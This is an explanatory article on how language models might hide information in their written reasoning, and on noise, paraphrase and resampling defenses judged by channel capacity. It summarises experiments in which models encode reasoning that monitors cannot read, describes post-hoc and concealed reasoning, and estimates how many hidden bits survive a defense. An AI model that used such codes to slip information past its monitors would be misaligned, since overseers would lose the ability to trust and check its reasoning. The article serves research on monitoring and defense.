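# Noise, paraphrase and resampling as defenses against hidden content in a model's intermediate steps

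## How a model's written reasoning can carry hidden information

AI language models often produce *intermediates*, which are things a model produces and then computes from before its final output. A model can work through a problem in writing, keep notes for itself, send a message to a second model, or draw an image that it then takes as input. The most familiar intermediate is written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Because it is in ordinary language, a person or another model can act as a *monitor*, reading it to see what the system is doing. Monitoring is less effective if the text also carries information the monitor cannot see. Several defenses aim to destroy such information without having to find it first. Developers can add noise, delete words or steps, have another model rewrite the text, discard a step and generate a new one, or alter the weights (the learned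 numbers) of the model that writes or reads the text.

### Why developers read the reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of processing layers. The new token is then added to the text and fed back in at the first layer. This loop is what people mean when they say a model reads its own earlier text.

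In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading AI systems, information inside the stack of layers moves only from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written text. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Models learn to write from human writing, so people can follow this text by default. The paper also notes that models need to reason in writing only on hard tasks. On easier ones they merely tend to, and that tendency can fade. Even on hard tasks, a model could in principle use words with meanings quite different from their usual ones.

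*Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors restricted to its actions and final outputs. OpenAI relies mainly on such monitoring to check whether its alignment methods work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the rationale that if training rewards only the outcome and never grades the reasoning, nothing in training directly pushes the model to conceal anything in its reasoning. Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less, because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that need supervision, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

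### Steganography and encoded reasoning

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, such as a picture or a letter. It conceals that there is a message at all, whereas encryption only makes the message unreadable. The hidden information is called the *payload* and is measured in bits. A free choice between two equally good phrasings can carry one bit, and a choice among sixteen can carry four. The *capacity* of an intermediate is the most payload that can reliably pass through it from writer to reader.

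In *encoded reasoning*, the payload is a step in the model's own thinking, which the model writes in a form the monitor cannot read and uses later. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, built a small example by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on a task where it had to work out an election year before it could tell a user's politics and agree with them. One version wrote out its reasoning, while another wrote none and instead encoded the year in its choice among 18 stock opening sentences. The second version matched the user's views more often than a model trained to answer straight away. A control model that picked its opening sentence at random gained nothing, so the benefit came from the code rather than from extra words to compute over. A choice among 18 openings carries at most about 4.2 bits, and in two of the six training runs the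 model never learned to use even this small code accurately.

Roger and Greenblatt had to teach their model its code. Hiding information without a ready-made code is harder. According to *NEST*, a paper on hidden reasoning in language models, the model must compute an intermediate result and work it into coherent text about something else, both in a single pass through its layers. Whether current models do this has to be tested, though OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra unable to do it in the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

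Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor without containing a hidden code, and defenses against hidden codes do little about these cases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out two requirements that help sort them: the conclusion must causally depend on the written steps, and the steps must include every critical factor behind the conclusion.

When a model ignores its written reasoning, its answer doesn't depend on the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarizes early evidence that answers often stayed the same when researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) call this post-hoc reasoning, where the model has its answer before or soon after it starts writing, and the text works backward from that answer. In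 encoded reasoning, by contrast, the model does use the text, so removing it lowers performance, but the model relies on a convention beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

A model's written reasoning can fail to disclose something that affected its answer. If a prompt contains a hint that favors one answer, a model may follow the hint and never mention it. Liu and colleagues describe a more extreme case, internalized reasoning, in which the model reasons in its layers and the text is filler. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of the subject, puts in a separate category designs that loop their internal state and so can reason at any length without words. In all these cases, rewriting the text cannot remove the missing step because it was never there.

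Illegible text may or may not carry hidden information. OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning with strange word choices, and Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, say it is unclear whether these were harmless or an attempt at encoding. Odd text can be a by-product of training that serves no purpose, and text that does carry hidden information can read normally. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* counts reasoning as encoded whether it is openly undecodable or hidden inside readable prose. On either view, strange wording alone is weak evidence, and one has to know whether the model goes on to use what the monitor cannot read.

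### How a code could arise without intent

The argument that ordinary training might produce such codes goes back to *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Ray, 2022), a post on an online forum for alignment research. The argument has two parts. First, language offers many ways to express the same thing. A hungry person can mention hunger, a rumbling stomach or the wish for a snack, and can also vary word order, punctuation and spelling. Ray calls this freedom the "null space" of language. Second, developers train models to get the right final result, and training will strengthen any pattern in the text that helps, whether or not a person could understand it.

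Ray describes a hypothetical system that reasons in several steps and sees, only at the first step, some information that would help with the final answer. The developers sample many chains of reasoning, score them, add the successful ones to the training data, train on those, and repeat. At first, the model's choice between equivalent phrasings is random with respect to the task. By chance, some choices correlate with the useful information, and chains where that happens succeed slightly more often. Training on these chains leads the next version of the model to make those choices a little more regularly, and its later steps come to respond to them. After enough rounds, the text carries the information to later steps in a way people do not notice. Ray stresses that this requires no deception or model of what the reader knows. It also doesn't require elaborate reinforcement learning, since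 training on the model's own successful outputs is enough.

Ray offered this as a conjecture and sketched an experiment to test it. The experiment would give a system the extra information at the first step, remove it afterwards, and measure how much better the system does than one that never had it. A commenter writing as Vaniver asked why a model that had worked out a useful fact would not just write it down. Ray answered that hiding the fact is useful when stating it openly would require text the original model was unlikely to write, such as a newly invented term. Roger and Greenblatt later added a simpler reason, that training may penalize some steps for being too long or unwelcome to the user.

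The sharpest exchange under the post concerned the KL penalty. Developers who train a model this way often penalize it for drifting from the original, and they measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability the original model gives to a continuation $x$ in some context and $\pi(x)$ is the probability the trained model gives it. Ray had written that the penalty would push hidden correlations into the null space, where it would not touch them. A commenter objected that the penalty does not work like that. It is zero only when the two models give exactly the same probabilities. If the original is indifferent between two ways of expressing hunger and the trained model always uses one of them, the trained model pays, however alike the two sound to a person.

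Ray agreed that any change in the probabilities counts, and restated the claim. Hiding information changes the probabilities least where the original model was already uncertain, and optimization will push the information there. The change will also be hard to spot, because a model's probabilities shift anyway as it gets better at its task.

Hiding one bit in the choice between two phrasings makes the trained model diverge from the original, and the divergence is larger where the original strongly favors one phrasing. Suppose the original model gives each phrasing a probability of one half, and the trained model chooses between them according to some fact earlier in its context. In any one context the trained model's choice is certain, so the divergence is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. Now suppose the original model uses one of the phrasings 99 times in 100. The divergence is then close to zero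 when the trained model chooses the common phrasing, and $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, when it chooses the rare one. If it uses each equally often, the average is about 3.3 bits, over three times the divergence in the first case for the same one-bit payload.

The commenter also argued that language models learn near-perfect grammar early but are slow to produce coherent ideas, so they predict grammar much more confidently than content. If information is easier to hide where predictions are uncertain, a model under this penalty might do better to change what it writes than how it writes it. The commenter suggested weighting the penalty more heavily on punctuation, minor words and synonyms. Ray replied that training shifts a model's predictions everywhere, so some disagreement with the original will always appear in those places and will not by itself reveal a code. Ray thought only experiments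 could determine where codes would form.

### Format, wording and meaning

Anwar and colleagues describe three ways a model can hide information in text, using summaries of loan applications as examples. It can vary the format, which they call structural, by numbering the items in a list or marking them with dashes. It can vary the wording, which they call syntactic, by referring to an applicant's "employment" or "job". It can also vary the meaning, which they call semantic, by treating the same education as a strength or as a sign that the applicant is overqualified. Earlier experiments had already shown models learning to hide information in each of these ways under training pressure.

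Ray had in mind choices of format and wording, which are *surface choices* because they don't affect the meaning. Ray's critic expected the trouble in *meaning-level choices* about what to include and how to judge it. The difference matters for defenses because a model that rewrites a text while keeping its meaning can renumber the list and swap synonyms, but it can't change the verdict on the applicant's education.

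Wording and meaning don't separate cleanly. One commenter on Ray's post observed that different ways of expressing hunger are not really equivalent to people, who pick up mood and personality from them. On this view, the null space is smaller than it looks, and someone has to decide which differences a rewrite may discard.

### Who reads the payload

A payload is useful only to a reader that can decode it. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a French text, which contains information but doesn't help readers who know only English. They therefore call a text steganographic when it helps a reader who can decode it more than it helps a comparable reader who cannot, and they call the difference the *steganographic gap*.

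The model that writes encoded reasoning also reads it later in the same chain of thought. This is the easiest arrangement for a code, because the same weights encode and decode the text, and training adjusts both abilities together. The model usually has the original question in its context, so the encoded text only needs to carry what the model has worked out since.

The reader can also be a separate run of the same model, or a different model. In Vaniver's example, a model reads a passage and takes notes, and then a second run of the same model must answer questions from the notes alone. Hidden information is more useful here because the second run can't see the passage, so Vaniver expected more pressure to hide information in the notes. If the second reader is a different model, the two models also need to share a code.

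A model *trained* on the text does not need the code beforehand. Developers often train one model on text that another has produced, which is called *distillation*, and training tends to pick up regularities that run through thousands of examples. Anwar and colleagues discuss this in connection with a test in which researchers rewrite a model's reasoning and train a fresh model on the result. If the payload survives the rewriting, the fresh model can learn to use it too. So a rewrite might keep the payload from a model that reads the text once, but not from one trained on many such texts.

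### The first list of remedies

In a comment on Ray's post, a user called Hoagy described, at least in outline, most of the defenses now under study. Hoagy had been working on a related problem, how to make a game-playing agent put its internal state into words and then continue from those words alone, and had realized that such an agent would have a strong incentive to hide extra information in them.

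Hoagy's first suggestion was to have a separate language model reword the text without changing its meaning, so that the reasoning model had to respond to similar sentences in similar ways. Hoagy had called this component a "Synonymizer" in a post from earlier in 2022, *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*.

Another suggestion was to train several models separately and make them respond to each other's thoughts. In *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, Hoagy explains that this might help because two models that learned from human language will use its ordinary meanings similarly, but nothing leads them to the same secret code. Training the pair together would remove this advantage, because they would eventually settle on a shared code. The post therefore proposes penalizing each model for text that the other model, or its own earlier version, would have been unlikely to write. Hoagy worried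 that even this would leave the mechanisms for hiding information in place, so the hiding could return quickly once the penalty was removed.

The comment also proposed dropout, the random deletion of parts of the reasoning, so that a model could not count on a hidden message spread over several sentences surviving intact. Its last proposal was to have the model also write a few non-linguistic bits, which nobody would optimize and which researchers would focus on interpreting. The model could use these bits for thoughts that are hard to put into words, so it would have less reason to hide them in the prose.

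Hoagy had not properly tested any of this. Ray accepted all of it as possible mitigation and explained most of it in terms of capacity. In Ray's account, dropout adds noise, which lowers how much information can get through, while separately trained models create a barrier that is hard for optimization to cross. But Ray thought it was premature to work on remedies before anyone had demonstrated and measured the phenomenon. Another commenter thought doing so might be fairly simple. After the model had reasoned undisturbed, a person could reword each step without changing its meaning and see whether the answers got worse.

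## How much can be hidden and how much a defense can remove

Ray explained most of these remedies by their effect on capacity. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, defines capacity exactly and gives an upper limit on how much payload can survive an alteration of the text.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity $X$ takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

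$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

The formula gives 4 bits for sixteen equally likely payloads, and less if some are more likely than others. If a model uses one of two phrasings 99 times in 100, the choice has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so a writer who keeps to those proportions to avoid looking unusual can hide at most that much in each choice on average.

*Mutual information* measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

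$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$. Suppose a reader knows only that the payload is one of sixteen, and the text narrows it down to four that are equally likely. The uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 2, so the text has given the reader 2 bits. The conditional version, $I(X;Y \mid Q)$, is what $Y$ reveals about $X$ to someone who already knows $Q$, such as the question a model is answering.

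A channel is anything that turns an input into a possibly altered output. Its capacity is the highest mutual information between input and output that a sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each input. Shannon proved that a sender who uses the channel many times can transmit at any rate below capacity with almost no errors, given a suitable error-correcting code. No code can do this at a rate above capacity.

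Fano's inequality is more useful when a model has only one text to hide something in. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, use it to prove that no hiding scheme can exceed capacity. For an $n$-bit payload whose values are all equally likely, the inequality implies that a reader who gets $I$ bits of information about the payload will decode it wrongly with probability at least $1 - (I+1)/n$. If a text reveals 3 bits about a 20-bit payload, the reader will fail to recover the whole payload at least 80 percent of the time.

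### A bound on what gets through

Roger and Greenblatt test defenses on a simple chain. A writer receives a public question $Q$ and a random bit string $M$, the payload, and writes an answer $A_1$ that hides $M$. The defender alters $A_1$ to produce $A_2$. A reader who has $Q$ and $A_2$ then tries to recover $M$.

Suppose the defender works only from $A_1$ and $Q$, perhaps with some randomness of its own. To someone who already knows $Q$ and $A_1$, the altered text $A_2$ then reveals nothing further about $M$, so $I(M;A_2 \mid A_1,Q) = 0$. The information that $M$ and $A_1$ together give about $A_2$ splits in two ways:

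$$\begin{aligned} I(M,A_1;A_2 \mid Q) &= I(A_1;A_2 \mid Q) + I(M;A_2 \mid A_1,Q) \\ &= I(M;A_2 \mid Q) + I(A_1;A_2 \mid M,Q). \end{aligned}$$

The last term of the top line is zero. The last term of the bottom line is at least zero, because mutual information is never negative. Therefore

$$I(M;A_2 \mid Q) \;\le\; I(A_1;A_2 \mid Q).$$

The payload that gets past the defense cannot exceed the information that the altered text retains about the original, whatever code the writer uses. This follows from the data processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information about its source. The bound also holds if the writer and reader share a secret key, as long as the defender's changes don't depend on that key.

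It does not hold if the defender has the payload from a source other than $A_1$. For example, a rewriting model given the same private document as the writer could itself put the payload into $A_2$.

If the defender changes nothing, the right-hand side is the entropy of the original text given the question. In 2023 Roger and Greenblatt estimated this entropy for Llama2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta. Its answers averaged 783 bits in 1,274 bytes of text for general instructions and 521 bits in 807 bytes for math questions, or a little over 0.6 bits per byte in both cases. If the defender instead discards $A_1$ and answers the question afresh, the bound is zero, but this also removes everything the writer contributed.

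A defense can lower the bound only by making $A_2$ depend less on $A_1$, but useful content also reaches the reader through that dependence. The derivation gives the same bound if $M$ is replaced with a useful finding. If only 3 bits of the original get through, all of them may be payload, and the reader can't learn more than 3 bits of anything the writer discovered.

Monitors face a related limit. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider an ideal monitor that predicts some property $Y$ of a model's output, such as whether its code cheats on tests. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy the monitor gains by reading the reasoning $A$ as well as the prompt $Q$. They prove that

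$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;A \mid Q)}.$$

If the reasoning contains 0.02 bits about the property, reading it can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. A harsh enough defense therefore also leaves little information about the property for a monitor that reads only the altered text. The same paper shows that reasoning can contain information about a model's output without helping the monitor, because that information may concern other features of the output.

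A good defense is selective about what it removes. Let $G$ be the meaning of $A_1$, so that each text has one meaning but a meaning can have many wordings. Then

$$I(A_1;A_2 \mid Q) = I(G;A_2 \mid Q) + I(A_1;A_2 \mid G,Q),$$

where the last term is the part that comes from wording alone. An ideal paraphraser would choose new wording without regard to the old, which makes that term zero and leaves the meaning intact. Take a text with ten free choices between equally good phrasings and one choice among four equally good examples. It can hide 12 bits, and ideal paraphrasing leaves 2. To remove those as well, the defender has to replace the example. That costs nothing if any of the four would do, but it may destroy the finding if the writer had worked out that this example was the right one.

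In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) use file compression to set an upper limit on how much a choice of wording can hide. A lossless program has to preserve the exact text, while a lossy one can keep just one text from each group of equivalent texts. The limit is the difference in size between the two compressed files.

None of these quantities measures how hard the information is to extract. In Roger and Greenblatt's election example, the year followed from the user's biography, so the payload had no entropy given the prompt, and a reader with unlimited computing power would have learned nothing from the coded opening sentence. The code still helped, because the model could not work out the year and use it without writing anything down. In their tests of defenses, Roger and Greenblatt avoid this difficulty by making $M$ random, so that nobody can compute it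 from the question.

Anwar and colleagues' definition of the steganographic gap instead counts the information that a reader of limited ability can use. Processing a text can increase this quantity. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it lets a reader who couldn't break the encryption use the message. So the bound above limits how much of a random payload can get through a defense, but not how much the altered text can help a model with limited computation.

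### Estimating capacity from decoded messages

There are far too many possible texts for anyone to compute $I(A_1;A_2 \mid Q)$ directly. Roger and Greenblatt instead hide many random $n$-bit messages, apply the defense, and record the share $f$ that the reader decodes perfectly. They estimate capacity as

$$C = n - (1-f)\log_2\frac{2^n-1}{1-f} - f\log_2\frac{1}{f}.$$

The formula assumes that all $2^n$ messages are equally likely and that, when decoding fails, each of the $2^n - 1$ wrong messages is equally likely to come out. The decoded message then has an entropy of $n$ bits. The two subtracted terms are the entropy that remains once the original message is known, so the difference is the mutual information between the original and decoded messages.

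With $n = 4$ there are sixteen messages. If the reader decodes half of them perfectly,

$$C = 4 - \tfrac12\log_2 30 - \tfrac12\log_2 2 \approx 4 - 2.45 - 0.5 = 1.05 \text{ bits}.$$

Perfect decoding half the time is thus worth about a quarter of the message, because the reader can't tell the correct results from the scrambled ones. If $f = 1/16$, the reader does no better than guessing, and

$$C = 4 - \tfrac{15}{16}\log_2 16 - \tfrac1{16}\log_2 16 = 4 - 3.75 - 0.25 = 0.$$

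For long messages, the estimate approaches $fn$. For example, decoding half of a set of 30-bit messages gives an estimate of 14 bits, close to $fn = 15$.

The estimate can be too low because a message that comes out wrong is rarely lost entirely. Suppose the reader always recovers the first three bits of a 4-bit message and has to guess the fourth. Half the messages come out perfectly, so the formula again gives 1.05 bits, but the reader has actually received 3. The error can be far larger with longer messages. If one bit in every 30-bit message always came out wrong, $f$ would be zero and the estimate practically zero, although the other 29 bits had survived. A writer could still deliver most of the payload intact by using some of the bits for error correction.

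Roger and Greenblatt compared two other estimators. One treats each bit as a separate channel with its own error rate. It handles the three-bits-out-of-four case correctly but gives too low a figure when each message arrives either intact or as noise. If half of a set of 30-bit messages arrive intact and the rest arrive as noise, each bit is wrong about a quarter of the time, and the per-bit estimate is under 6 bits, while the whole-message formula gives 14. The other estimator counts how many bits are wrong in each message. It gave the highest figures, mostly because of overfitting. On 256 random 30-bit messages, it reported 0.1 bits when the true figure was zero. Their results did not depend much on which of the three estimators they used.

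Even an exact calculation of this kind would cover only one hiding scheme and one decoder. A better decoder might extract more from the same altered text, and a better writer might choose a different code. Roger and Greenblatt tried to allow for this by building schemes from arbitrary programs that could call language models. These schemes had more computation and planning than a model would have while writing, so they probably overstate what models of the time could do. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that future models might find codes that people would not think of, based on irregularities of language that are hard to describe. Their measured figure is therefore evidence about the schemes they tried, whereas the data processing bound covers all schemes but is hard to calculate.

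### The active warden

The study of defenses that alter messages is much older than language models. Anderson and Petitcolas trace the modern subject to the prisoners' problem, which Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. A warden carries their messages and reads them all, so they must hide the plan inside innocent text. Simmons used the story to raise a problem from arms control that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each had to make sure that the other's sensors could not secretly send additional information.

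A *passive* warden only reads the messages and punishes the prisoners if something looks wrong. An *active* warden also changes the messages. Paraphrasing and dropout are active, since they alter what the reader receives whether or not anyone has found a payload. Anderson and Petitcolas mention postal censors who deleted the X's from lovers' letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which kept the ordinary meaning but destroyed the payload. The recipient noticed and wired back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

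Anderson and Petitcolas argue that an active warden can close the channel completely if the warden understands the communication as well as the prisoners do and the innocent content can be cleanly separated from the choices about how to express it. The warden can then replace each of those choices with a random one. They give the example of a software author who hides a mark by swapping fragments of code for equivalent ones, and a pirate who tries to erase it the same way. The pirate can remove the mark entirely if the pirate's program includes every equivalence the author used, but some of the mark survives if the author knows more equivalences. This example suggests a weakness in using a weaker, trusted model to rewrite a stronger model's text, because the stronger model may recognize equivalences that the weaker one does not.

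Often the innocent content can't be separated from the free choices that could hide a message. A story's locations and their order could carry a message, for example, and removing it might require a new plot. Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that in such cases the warden can only reduce the hidden channel's capacity by adding random changes of his own.

### A game with two budgets

How much the warden can reduce capacity depends on how much damage the warden may do. O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998), in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, treated this as a game between a hider and an attacker, and Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, developed the full theory. The hider starts with an innocent original $S$ and turns it into $X$, which contains the payload. The warden turns $X$ into $Y$ and passes it on. A distortion measure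 scores how far apart two versions are. The hider must keep $X$ within a budget $D_1$ of $S$, and the warden must keep $Y$ within a budget $D_2$ of $X$. The capacity is the value of the game,

$$C = \max_{\text{hider}}\;\min_{\text{warden}}\;\bigl[\,I(U;Y \mid K) - I(U;S \mid K)\,\bigr].$$

Here $K$ is whatever the hider and reader share, such as a key, and $U$ is the codeword the hider picks to represent the payload. The positive term is what the reader learns about the codeword. The negative term is the capacity lost by having to fit the codeword to an original that the hider did not choose.

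The warden's best strategy is a form of lossy compression. Among all versions of the text within the damage budget, the warden looks for the one that retains the least information about what the hider sent. This is the data processing bound with a limit on quality loss.

Wang and Moulin calculate the capacity for a simple case. The original is a string of fair coin flips, and the budgets $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the shares of bits that the hider and the warden may change. If $D_1$ is large enough, the capacity per bit of text is $h(D_1) - h(D_2)$, where $h(D)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $D$ and $1-D$. A hider who may change 40 percent of the bits can send 0.97 bits of payload per bit of text if the warden does nothing, but only 0.25 if the warden may change 20 percent. A separate formula applies when the hider's budget is small. Under it, a hider limited to 10 percent, half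 the warden's budget, can still send 0.06 bits per bit of text. The warden can reduce the capacity to zero only if allowed to change half the bits, which amounts to replacing the text with random bits.

In this example, the hider loses no capacity by making the payload undetectable. Wang and Moulin show that the best code can produce text with exactly the same statistics as innocent text, so a passive warden who finds nothing suspicious has learned nothing about how much hidden information is getting through. This result depends on the original text being uniformly random. In general, making the payload undetectable can reduce the hider's capacity.

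*The Gaussian Watermarking Game* (Cohen and Lapidoth, first presented in 2000) solves the game for data, such as sound samples, with random values from a bell curve. If every message must stay within budget, the capacity is positive unless the warden's budget is very large. If the budgets apply only on average, the capacity is zero, because the warden can leave most messages alone and wipe out a few, so no code can be almost free of errors. Some messages can still get through, however, and a model might gain a good deal from a code that works four times in five.

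They also show that a hider has strictly more capacity against a warden who can only add noise unrelated to the text than against one whose changes may depend on it, so the best attack takes the text into account. But their proof that no hider can exceed the capacity assumes the warden knows how the hider's code works, apart from the secret key. A defender facing a code that a model invented usually doesn't know this, so the true capacity may be higher than the game's value.

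The order of moves also matters. In the game, the hider commits to a strategy before the warden chooses an attack. Roger and Greenblatt adopt the same order because developers could train a paraphraser after freezing the weights of the model whose text it rewrites. If the model instead keeps training while the paraphraser stays fixed, the model moves last and can adapt to the defense, which may give it a higher capacity than the game allows.

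Applying the game to language models also takes some reinterpretation, because a model writes from scratch and has no innocent original to stay close to. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, note that the field has moved from modifying existing texts to generating new ones, so the limit on modification is no longer the main constraint on capacity. The hider's budget is then how much quality the text can lose and still survive training. Roger and Greenblatt measure both sides' budgets as losses in answer quality. The hider's loss is the difference between answers with and without a hidden message, and the defender's is the difference between answers before and after paraphrasing.

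Distortion of meaning is harder to define than distortion of bits. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, extend the game by grouping symbols into classes of synonyms. The hider chooses only the meaning, chance picks a synonym, and the reader looks only at the meaning of what arrives. Each side has limits on how much it may change the symbols and how much it may change the meaning. They prove that hiding a payload in the meaning doesn't always protect it better. Without extra tolerance for changes in meaning, the capacity can't exceed that of the ordinary game, because there are fewer meanings than symbols to choose from. This setup resembles a model whose every message goes through an ideal paraphraser. In the theory, however, each symbol must belong to exactly one class, while real phrases overlap in meaning.

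These capacities also describe long sequences, in which the hider can spread a payload over many symbols. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) gives a single-use version of the game and recovers Moulin and O'Sullivan's capacity as the limit for long messages. A single short note from one model to another is closer to the single-use case.

### Bits per kilobyte, per handover and in total

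Researchers can state capacity per kilobyte of text, per handover or for a whole trace. A *handover* is one transfer of an intermediate from its writer to its reader, with the defense applied in between. Roger and Greenblatt measured capacity per answer and then divided by the length of the answers. They found just under 2 bits per answer after paraphrasing, which gave their headline limit of 3 bits per kilobyte.

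Bits per kilobyte make it easy to compare defenses on texts of different lengths. Yan and colleagues report growing use of a related measure, the share of a text's entropy that the payload takes up, because it allows fairer comparisons between models whose writing differs in predictability. By that measure, 3 bits per kilobyte is about half a percent of the entropy in Llama2-7B-Chat's answers. But a rate per kilobyte is misleading if the capacity doesn't grow with length. A choice among sixteen opening sentences carries 4 bits whether the answer is one kilobyte long or a hundred, so its rate is 4 bits per kilobyte in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Several of the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt tested also had a capacity that didn't grow with length, so it is risky to multiply their rate by the length of a modern reasoning trace.

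For a model that hides its own reasoning, the number of bits per handover matters most, because each hidden result has to arrive before the model can use it in the next step. Roger and Greenblatt suggest applying the defense at several points in a long chain of thought. At 3 bits per kilobyte, ten kilobytes rewritten at once could carry 30 bits to the next step, while rewriting after every kilobyte would allow only 3 at a time. A hidden 20-bit result would then need at least seven handovers.

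If the model can reread all the altered text, it may be able to collect the hidden bits that survive in each piece. Applying the data processing argument to each piece in turn shows that the total limit is the sum of the limits for the separate handovers. If each step sees only the latest note, information the model had at the start must pass through every handover, so the total limit is the lowest limit of any single handover.

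The number of bits per handover also matters when one model sends a message to another, and even a few bits may be too many. One bit can signal whether to go ahead with a plan the models already share, and 3 bits can single out one of eight options. A defense that leaves 3 bits per message may stop two models from exchanging a complicated argument but still let them coordinate on something simple.

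The total number of hidden bits matters to a reader who can collect a whole trace before acting on it. At a true rate of 3 bits per kilobyte, a model would need about 85 kilobytes of altered text to leak a 256-bit encryption key. A hundred kilobytes would carry 300 bits, or about 37 characters at 8 bits each.

When a model is trained on the text, hidden information can add up across the entire training set. If a defense leaves only 0.01 bits in each document, that is far too little to decode from a single document, but 100,000 documents could together carry up to 1,000 bits.

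## Adding noise and dropping words or steps

Random damage is the simplest way to limit a payload, because the defender doesn't have to understand the text or know the code. The defender can change, blank out, or delete symbols at random. The remaining capacity depends on how many symbols the defender damages and whether the reader can tell which ones.

### Flips, erasures and deletions

Suppose the payload sits in a row of two-way choices of one bit each, such as "job" or "employment". In the *binary symmetric channel*, noise flips each bit with probability $p$, and nothing shows the reader which bits have changed. The capacity per bit sent is

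$$C = 1 - h(p),$$

where the entropy $h(p)$ is what the reader would need to learn about each bit to locate the flips. With 10 percent flips, $h(p)$ is 0.47 and about 0.53 bits get through. Flipping a tenth of the bits therefore removes nearly half the capacity.

In the *erasure channel*, an erased bit leaves a visible gap, so the reader loses only that bit. If a fraction $e$ of the bits is erased, the capacity is therefore $1-e$. With 20 percent erasures, the channel can carry at most 0.8 bits of information per bit sent.

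The *deletion channel* also removes bits, but it leaves no gaps where they were. If the second and fifth bits of 101100 go missing, an erasure channel delivers 1?11?0 and a deletion channel delivers 1110. The reader no longer knows which position each surviving bit came from. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, give this loss of synchronization as the main reason the capacity is so hard to calculate. Shannon's early work settled the capacity for erasures, but there is still no exact formula for deletions. Deletions can never leave more capacity than erasures do, which is easy to prove, as *An Overview of Capacity Results for Synchronization Channels* (2019) points out, because anyone who receives a text with marked gaps can close them up.

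Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit*, used AI agents to develop a computer-assisted proof that determines the deletion capacity to within 0.0095 bits at every deletion rate. The table lists those values beside the exact capacities for flips and erasures.

| Share of bits damaged | Flips | Unmarked deletions | Marked erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
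| 10% | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Deletions look nearly as destructive as flips here, but that is partly because each symbol has only two values. Tavakoli, Nguyen and Bose (2026), in *Combinatorial Capacity Bounds for the q-ary Deletion Channel*, show that for an alphabet of $q$ symbols the capacity satisfies

$$(1-d)\log_2 q - h(d) \;\le\; C \;\le\; (1-d)\log_2 q,$$

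where $d$ is the deletion rate. The upper limit is the erasure capacity. The lower one follows because the pattern of deletions has an entropy of $h(d)$ per symbol, so a reader who doesn't know the pattern is worse off by at most that much. This cost stays the same however much each symbol carries. If every symbol is a choice among 1,024 values, it carries 10 bits undamaged. Erasing 20 percent of the symbols leaves 8 bits per symbol, and deleting them leaves at least 7.28.

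Words in ordinary prose carry far less than 10 bits each because they have to fit their sentences. That constraint also means a reader can often tell where a word is missing, as in "she put the on the table". If steps are numbered, a gap in the numbering shows where one was dropped. Deleting words or steps from readable text is therefore probably better described by the erasure column than by the deletion column.

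Llama2-7B-Chat's answers have an average entropy of 783 bits. If a defender blanked out a random fifth of the words in such an answer, the rest would keep at least 80 percent of that entropy, or 626 bits, because words partly predict one another and a random selection holds at least its proportional share. Closing the gaps could remove at most another 0.72 bits per word, or around 150 bits for an answer of about 210 words. The data processing bound on the payload would still be above 450 bits, so deleting words at this rate can't guarantee a payload close to zero.

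### Why redundancy protects a payload

A writer can protect a payload by repeating it. If the writer sends each bit three times through a channel that flips 10 percent of bits, and the reader takes the majority, the reader gets the bit wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Sending it five times lowers this to 0.9 percent. If the channel instead erases 20 percent of bits, it erases all three copies less than 1 percent of the time.

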